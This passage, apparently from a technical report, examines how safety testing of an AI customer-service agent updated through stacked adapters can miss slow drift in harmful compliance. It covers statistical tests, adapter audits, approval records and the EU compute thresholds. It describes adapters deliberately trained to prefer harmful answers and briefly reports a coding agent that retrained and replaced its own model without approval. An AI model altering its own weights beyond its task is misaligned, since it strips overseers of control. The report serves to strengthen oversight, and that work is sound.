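Suppose every update raises harmful compliance by 2 percentage points, and the telephone company blocks an update only if the rise since the previous version exceeds the margin of error. Each update has only a 7% to 14% chance of being blocked. That chance shrinks as the agent gets worse, because the margin of error grows with the rate of harmful compliance. After ten updates pass, harmful compliance has risen from 5.8% to 25.8%.

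Comparing the agent with the released model would reveal the problem much sooner. After three updates, the expected rise is 6 points and the margin is about 5. After five, the expected rise is 10 points, and the test would detect it about 95% of the time. SafeAnchor's repair trigger also uses the original refusal rate as its reference.

Aharon and colleagues recorded small losses adding up, though in mathematics rather than refusal. They merged four public adapters into Llama-3.1 one at a time at full strength, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by 2.2, 3.4, 2.2 and 1.4 points. With 1,319 problems, the margin of error for the difference between two independent measurements is about 3.6 points, so none of the four losses could be distinguished from measurement noise on its own, although the total of 9.2 points clearly could.

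Using the same requests for both versions makes the comparison more sensitive, because the company can ignore every request that both versions handle the same way. If b requests change from refusal to compliance and c change in the opposite direction, the rise is (b − c)/n, with a margin of about

1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For example, if 10 of the 240 requests change to compliance and 2 change to refusal, the rise is 3.3 points with a margin of 2.8. Treating the two measurements as independent would give a margin of 4.7 points, which is too wide to detect the rise. Pairing also identifies the 12 requests that changed, few enough for the safety team to read the answers.

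Very small losses are hard to detect even with pairing. A 2-point rise is about five requests out of 240, and even if all five changes go in the same direction, that would happen by chance one time in 16. Larger test sets help only slowly, since halving the margin of error takes four times as many requests. Without pairing, a company would need about 2,500 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5.8% to 7.8%.

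Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Four measurements after each of ten updates make 40 comparisons, and about two would fall outside a 95% margin even if nothing had changed. The company should repeat a suspicious result on fresh requests before it acts.

### What to measure after each update

The four basic measurements are compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, skill at every task learned so far, and behaviour in tasks that use tools. A company that changes the agent's tone should also test honesty, which can fall even when the agent still refuses harmful requests as reliably as before.

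An agent's skill matters when interpreting safety results, because a judging model can label a broken agent's answers unsafe. When Paul built adapters by writing a behavioural direction directly into the weights, the models produced only incoherent repetition. A small judging model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, labelled 99.4% of the answers unsafe, while GPT-4o found nothing harmful in 300 of them. The small judge also missed some real failures, in which an adapter that Paul had trained for a long time to prefer harmful answers declined a request and then offered other help towards the same goal.

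To test how the agent uses tools, the telephone company could copy its account database, fill the copy with invented customers and give the agent tasks where it should check an identity, ask a question or decline. A program can then check what the agent changed in the database, which is more reliable than judging what it wrote. Among published tests, the one in *Practice Makes Unsafe* suits repeated use because it resets everything between tasks except the agent's saved skills. Shao and colleagues' 140 risky computer tasks would also work, but only for detecting large changes, because the margin of error for a difference between two independent measurements is about 11 points at the original agent's 39.5% unsafe rate.

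General tests can miss changes that matter in a particular business. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives a sample record of a model that recommended urgent care 29.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. Such a model might still refuse every harmful request. According to the record, nobody had examined versions saved during training, so the point at which the behaviour changed was unknown.

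An agent that learns from its own conversations could also learn the test requests. The company has to keep test conversations out of the training data and hold back some test requests for occasional use. Even then, results from fixed requests are little guide to how the agent would withstand a determined attacker.

### Cheaper checks on adapter files

A company can run some checks on an adapter's files alone and reject unsuitable adapters before running any safety tests. In the audit by Aharon and colleagues, an adapter fails if its settings name the wrong base model or if the total size of its weight change is below 1.0. They state that any limit from 0.1 to 1.5 would lead to the same decisions, but a limit of 1.5 would have excluded an adapter they accepted, which measured 1.07.

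The name check caught an adapter whose public page listed it for Llama-3.1 but whose settings named Llama-3. When the researchers added this adapter to a merge of four sound ones, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. A quick behavioural test on ten short prompts missed the fault, because the adapter changed the model's predictions no more than sound adapters did.

Of the 62 randomly sampled public adapters that loaded correctly, 41 were labelled for a different base model and 11 had almost no effect. Many of the 41 may work well on the model their makers intended. An adapter can also pass the audit and still be unsafe.

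Paul tried to detect harmful training from the weights themselves, using 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Ten were healthy adapters trained on good example answers. Most of the others were trained through DPO with the pairs of answers reversed, so that the model learned to prefer the worse one. Paul scored each weight change with a simple classifier, which correctly separated healthy from altered adapters in all 11 held-out test cases.

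This perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Paul trained no healthy adapters with DPO, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method instead of the harm. When Paul applied a classifier trained on healthy and DPO adapters to adapters with directions written into their weights, it rated all of them healthier than every DPO adapter. The adapters with written-in directions could not produce coherent text, so the failure may not extend to working ones.

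The score's rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance has a similar weakness, because it mostly reflects the gap between healthy adapters, which scored about 0.001, and DPO adapters, which scored about 0.999. The classifier also flagged adapters trained to be unhelpful, although they carried out only 15.3% of harmful requests. Healthy adapters carried out 11.2%, and those trained to prefer harmful answers carried out 26.6%. Paul also didn't test stacked adapters. A company could therefore use such a score to decide which updates to test first, but not to approve them.

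### Records, rollback and approval

To know what it has tested, a company needs to record the base model, every adapter, their order or strengths, any router settings, the training data and the test results. A file name is not enough, because someone can change the file without changing its name. Aharon and colleagues recorded each adapter's SHA-256 fingerprint, a code calculated from the file's contents that changes if they do.

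Retraining the same adapter on new data requires another kind of record. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes recipe cards, which list the results to expect from a training recipe, because tests of one trained model do not describe the next. An auditor can check a card by running the recipe a few times. If the card gives a failure rate of at most 5% on a test and three out of five runs fail, the card is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of that many failures would be about 0.1% if it were right. For a stack, the card would also have to list the adapters underneath, because the same recipe can do more damage on a different stack.

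Returning to the previous version does little against slow drift. In the example of ten updates that each add 2 points, it would undo only 2 of the 20 points. Returning to the version after the third update would undo 14, but the agent would lose seven skills. Restoring old weights also does not remove any notes, saved skills or training examples that the faulty version produced. If the next adapter learns from them, the fault may return.

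The company should set its limits before it sees the test results, and someone outside the team that wants the new skill should approve the update. Approval also has to cover unplanned changes, as when Irregular's coding agent retrained and replaced its own model while fixing a software fault. One solution is for the server to load only files whose fingerprints are on an approved list. This works only if the agent cannot edit the list.

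### Can many small updates stay below the EU's threshold?

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model can become legally responsible as its provider, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The new provider's duties generally cover only the modification. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

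The guidelines estimate the computation for a typical language model as

6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Training an adapter with three passes over 5,000 examples of 500 tokens takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. A company could train more than 600,000 such adapters without reaching the threshold, even if the Commission added them all together. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations, which still allows about 90,000 adapters.

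The guidelines' section on modifiers has no rule for adding up successive modifications, but such a rule would make little difference for adapters. The larger problem is that the amount of computation used is a poor guide to how much refusal changes. The three harmless adapters that weakened Llama-3's refusal used only a tiny fraction of the computation threshold. The European Commission could still find a significant change below the threshold, since it calls the threshold indicative and requires case-by-case assessment. But its *General FAQ* tells developers that most fine-tuning will not make them providers.

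It is also unclear who is responsible for smaller modifications. The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that responsibility stays with the original provider, even though it did not make the change. When a provider updates its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life.

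From late 2027 or 2028, the EU's AI Act will apply stricter rules to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A telephone company's customer-service agent would probably not count as high-risk. A high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the legal requirements. Under Recital 128, changes that come from continued learning don't require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start.

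According to Schnurr, such changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. This makes the first approved version the point of comparison, as the drift calculation requires. But *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* notes that the Act's definition of a substantial modification contains no numerical threshold. Schnurr adds that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment, so a provider might try to include adapters it has not yet trained.
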